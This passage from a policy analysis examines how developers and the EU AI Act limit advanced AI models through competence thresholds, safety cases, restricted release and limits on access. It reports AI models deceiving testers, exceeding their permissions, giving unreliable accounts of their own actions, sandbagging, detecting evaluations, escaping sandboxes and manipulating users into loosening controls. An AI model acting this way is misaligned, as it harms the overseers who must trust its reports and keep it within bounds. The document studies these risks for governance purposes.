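Developers of ordinary language models also try to shape goals, and this affected a major product in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the decision followed internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do without checking back.

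Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the new model was better at complex tasks. But in some tests it turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done. These problems were not a lack of competence. Nor had great competence alone been enough to stop a release, since OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, under restrictions, despite its "critical" cyber skills. At least by OpenAI's account, it stopped this release because the new model tended to exceed its permissions.

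The case also suggests why competence and propensity are hard to adjust separately. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within scope. An agent that learns to work around obstacles may treat a failed test and a refused permission the same way, because both keep it from finishing the task. Training it to stop at every obstacle would make it safer but much less useful.

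Testing can miss such tendencies. If an agent stays within scope in all of 1,000 independent tests, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million tasks a day, that would allow up to 3,000 violations. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A developer who relies on propensity has to test it again for each new model and each new use.

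OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can withhold a model because of its tendencies, but OpenAI hasn't been consistently this cautious. Mint notes that AISI had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, and OpenAI released Astra.

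## Which limits do laws and developers' safety policies rely on?

Although OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of what the model tended to do, most written rules for advanced AI start from what a model can do. This is partly for convenience, because a regulator can set a competence threshold without knowing who will use a model or which tools they will connect to it.

### Thresholds for competence

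The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which are roughly the most advanced models on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also add a model it judges to have equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

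A model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of 6 × N × D, a model with 100 billion parameters passes that mark after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 10²⁵.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/440 as much. The threshold determines which companies have to assess and reduce the risks of their models. Unlike a cap on training, it doesn't stop anyone from building a larger model.

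The law uses the amount of computing that goes into training a model as a stand-in for its competence, and competence as a stand-in for risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* says systemic risks should be understood to increase "with model capabilities and model reach". The next recital says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of how general, capable and risky a model is. Computing has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training starts, while they can't test a model's skills until the model exists.

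Like a cap, a fixed threshold weakens as training methods improve. As budgets grow, unremarkable models also pass it. This second problem worried the independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the Act. They had assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to explore others not based on computing. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but it was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

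Developers' own policies set thresholds for particular skills, such as OpenAI's "critical" level in cybersecurity, which GPT-6 Astra reached. Stix and colleagues compare two 2025 thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's first threshold was the ability "to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Google DeepMind's would be met if people had used a model to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

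Anthropic's and DeepMind's thresholds sound alike but measure different things. A tester could in principle check whether a model meets Anthropic's threshold before anyone uses it for research. DeepMind's threshold describes something that has already happened, which depends on how much computing power and access the researchers gave the model. Even a very competent model would stay below DeepMind's threshold if nobody used it for AI research.

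### Tools and tendencies in the European Code

The Code requires companies to consider many sources of risk besides competence. An appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources."

| Group | Some of the entries |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Attacking computers; evading human oversight; using tools |
| Propensities | "Lawlessness"; harmful resistance to a change of goals; colluding with other AI systems |
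| Affordances and other sources | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; level of human oversight; poor infrastructure security; number of users |

The European Commission's list separates "capabilities to use tools" from "access to tools", which is the distinction between competence and affordance. Its third group is broader than affordances in this report's sense, because it also covers things like how the company releases the model and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The attack on Hugging Face involved entries from all three groups. The agents were skilled at hacking, they disregarded other people's legal rights, and the sandbox had a connection that its builders had underestimated.

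The groups carry different weight when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the four risks that every signatory has to assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the company must sort models into tiers. The tiers "are defined in terms of model capabilities" and "may additionally incorporate model propensities" and other measures. A company must consider tools when it looks for risks, but it can base its tiers on competence alone.

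The Code also gives eight examples of safety measures, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. None of them involves withholding a tool from the model or narrowing a permission. This is probably because the chapter applies to companies as providers of models, not of complete AI systems, and a different company often builds the system around the model. A support desk's developer, for instance, decides whether to add the script tool, and may never speak to the model's provider.

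Testing does take tools into account. Companies have to test a model with software and tools equivalent to those they expect its users to have, and with at least as much skill at drawing out its abilities as a relevant attacker would have. This should identify a model that seems ignorant in a text-only test but can look up what it needs with web search, though it won't show what a model could do with a tool that nobody foresaw.

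### Unable to do harm, or able but restrained

A company that wants to release a model has to explain why it thinks the risk is acceptable. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power justify risk with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI and divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two.

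The central claim can take two forms. An *inability argument* is that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. The evidence is tests in which the model fails even though skilled people do their best to make it succeed. A *control argument* is that the model may be able to cause the harm, but the limits around it would prevent this or keep the damage small. The evidence comes from attacking those limits.

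A developer could make either argument for Agent B, the invoice agent with a command line and a £500 daily cap. An inability argument would be that the model isn't good enough at hacking to get out of its sandbox. A control argument could be that the model might try to steal money, but the payment service would refuse to pay out more than £500 a day.

Inability arguments are attractive because they apply across deployments. If a model can't attack a network with any of the tools its customers might give it, the provider can sell it to a thousand companies without inspecting their sandboxes. A control argument covers only the set-up that someone has examined, and that set-up has to be examined again when the network rules change.

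A single success refutes an inability argument. After Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack, nobody could claim that it was unable to carry out an attack of that kind. A developer could still make a narrower claim, such as that the model can't do it without internet access. But then someone has to keep the model off the internet, so part of the safety case becomes a control argument.

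The argument can also fail before the model has the skill, because failed tests become harder to interpret. The Code requires testers to minimise "under-elicitation", which means failing to draw out a skill the model has, and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous skill, and the model then fails the test. Let s be the chance that the test misses the skill when it is there. A model without the skill always fails, so the chance that this one has it after all is

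0.2s / (0.2s + 0.8).

If s is 5%, the answer is about 1.2%, which might be low enough to proceed. If the model can often recognise a test and hide its abilities, so that s is 50%, the answer is about 11%. The same test result is much weaker evidence in the second case.

Lee and colleagues add that developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, whereas an aircraft's designers specify what it will do beforehand. A company that builds on someone else's model also may not control when the supplier updates it, so evidence that last month's version lacked a skill may not apply to the current version.

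The Code requires companies to state, in their reports to the EU's AI Office, the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which their safety arguments would no longer hold. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached so far.

Control arguments don't automatically expire when a model improves, but they get harder to make. To show that a sandbox will hold, someone has to attack it at least as well as the model could. OpenAI had tested the sandbox its agents escaped from in July, but the agents used flaws that the tests had missed. So developers come to depend on control arguments at about the time their own tests of the controls become least convincing. They can have models do the testing, as OpenAI did while its training was paused, but this depends on the models being willing to report everything they find.

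### Limiting who may use the competence

Developers who can't claim that their model lacks a skill, and don't yet trust their controls, can leave the skill in the model and restrict who uses it. The Code describes this as staged access, for example "limiting API access to vetted users" (an API lets other software use the model) and letting in more users as the company learns from experience.

Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the *blast radius*. It says a very useful skill can justify deployment when developers can limit the damage, for instance by controlling the agent's environment. In April 2026, it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for general release, in effect saying that it couldn't yet make this control argument for customers at large.

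In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but, as Axios reported, limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers. Defenders need the same skills as attackers, so their questions are hard for a filter to tell apart, but a company can at least check who is asking.

Restricted release limits who can use a model, so it protects mostly against misuse by people. It does little to prevent harm that a model causes on its own when an authorized person is using it. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three intrusions all began in the developers' own tests, so limiting access to approved customers would not have prevented them. On paper, the Code covers this gap, because signatories must find the risks acceptable before they continue developing or using a model, as well as before they sell it.

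Restricting a model's release also works only for a time. Anthropic doesn't intend its restriction to be permanent, and other developers may end its usefulness sooner by publishing an equally capable model. The Code allows for this in its rules on protecting models from theft, which don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download, because there would be little point in guarding it.

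### Apollo's reasons for starting with access

Apollo Research thinks policymakers shouldn't start with competence, at least for now. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), Stix and colleagues discuss *loss of control*, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They set aside minor cases, such as an OpenAI agent that bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They focus on events ranging from damage that would count as a national emergency in the United States to human extinction, and give three reasons why competence thresholds can't yet guide policy on such events.

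1. Researchers don't agree on which abilities and tendencies a system would need. The International AI Safety Report, a large expert review, includes persuasion and hacking in its discussion of the subject. The European Code's definition instead mentions power-seeking and resistance to changed goals, which are behaviours more than abilities.
2. Nor do they agree on what those abilities consist of. Many think a system that could survive and spread outside its developer's control would be dangerous, but they dispute whether it would have to be able to copy itself.
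3. Nobody can say how much of an ability is too much. The Anthropic and DeepMind thresholds for AI research use different measures, and neither company framed its threshold in terms of losing control.

They also point out that a disaster might require several abilities together, while companies usually set a separate threshold for each. Suppose a harmful project needs both hacking and persuasion, and a company's threshold for each is a 50% success rate on its tests. A model that scores 45% on both stays below the thresholds, but one that scores 60% on hacking and 5% on persuasion triggers extra safeguards. If the two parts succeed or fail independently, the first model completes the project 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20% of the time and the second 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% of the time, so the extra safeguards apply only to the less dangerous model.

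These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can name the level of skill at which people would lose control. They are weaker reasons to doubt thresholds for narrower harms. Completing a simulated attack on a company's network is fairly direct evidence that a model could attack a real one, whatever researchers think about self-replication. A threshold can also be useful without marking the point at which models become dangerous. The AI Act uses its threshold to decide which models need a closer look, and a rough threshold may be enough for that.

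### Deployment, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues recommend acting on three things outside the model, which people can change without first settling what it is capable of.

| What people control | What it covers | What they should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment context | Where the system works, and on what | Decide whether the use is high-stakes; work out how a failure could spread to connected systems |
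| Affordances | The resources it can reach | Ask whether the task needs each one; consider every action it would allow |
| Permissions | How it may use those resources | Grant the minimum; weigh the benefit against the loss of human oversight |

The first row covers the stakes of a use, which tool lists and sandboxes leave out. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps to select targets both work in a military setting, but a fault in the second could kill people. Stix and colleagues call a use high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

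They warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions. They want people to repeat the whole review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

The framework depends on competence more than its description suggests. To consider every action that an affordance would allow, a developer has to know what the system could do with it, which for a script tool depends on how well the model programs. The developer therefore still needs to test competence, but only for what this model could do with this tool in this setting, which is more manageable. Stix and colleagues wouldn't object, since they call their approach "complementary" and say that one built on capabilities would be "intuitive and ideal" if the science allowed it.

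### A remedy expected to weaken

Stix and colleagues say that the limits on access they recommend may stop working in the longer run, for two reasons. First, limits make systems less useful, which creates commercial and strategic pressure to relax them. Even if people are careful at first, they write, "expected economic gain will dictate that AI systems will be given more affordances", along with more permissions and more sensitive work. Second, the systems may become able to persuade people to loosen the limits or find ways around them.

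Either route leads to what they call a *state of vulnerability*, in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough skill, resources and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction. For example, when users asked an early language model about a certain very rare string of characters, it explained the word "distribute" instead. They conclude that once society is in this state, "every deployment is a roll of the dice", because solving the problem of goals would still leave such faults, and nobody can prove in advance that there won't be any.

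The dice analogy makes the outcome sound more certain than it is. If the chance of a disaster were 1% every year, the chance of at least one within a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it would keep rising towards certainty. If the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 2%. Stix and colleagues have a case for the first pattern, because the risk changes with each new model and each new use. But they also describe how people might produce something like the second, by holding the danger in "perennial suspension" through emergency plans, testing, monitoring and controls on what systems can affect. Whether a disaster is likely in the end depends on how fast these safeguards improve compared with the models.

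I don't think the commercial half of the forecast is much of a concession to critics of action lists, even though defenders of restricted access are predicting that such restrictions will fail. In this half, Gwern is predicting what people will choose. If a company gives an agent wider access because this is profitable, it has removed the old limit, which could have worked perfectly well until then.

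The second cause, a system getting around its limits, is closer to the critics' own argument because it shows that the limits no longer bound what the system can do. Stix and colleagues were more cautious about this cause. They called it plausible for much more advanced systems and noted that experts seemed to think the models of 2025 weren't capable enough to cause a loss of control. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox that engineers had just repaired. This was far from a national emergency, but it suggests that systems had begun to get around their limits sooner than the cautious wording implied.

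Even if the forecast is right, restricting access could still help for a time. Stix and colleagues expect tighter limits on access to make a loss of control less likely, less severe and easier to reverse, as long as people maintain the limits and AI systems can't get around them. Much of what Stix and colleagues would restrict, such as cloud accounts, credentials and internet access, is also what the critics say matters.

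The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill holds only until the model improves enough to gain that skill. Restricted release stops being a safeguard once someone publishes an equally good model. A company can restore limits on access after lifting them, as OpenAI did when it took its models in training off the live internet. But once a model has passed a test of a dangerous skill, its developer can't go back to claiming inability without returning to an older model or training a new one that lacks the skill.
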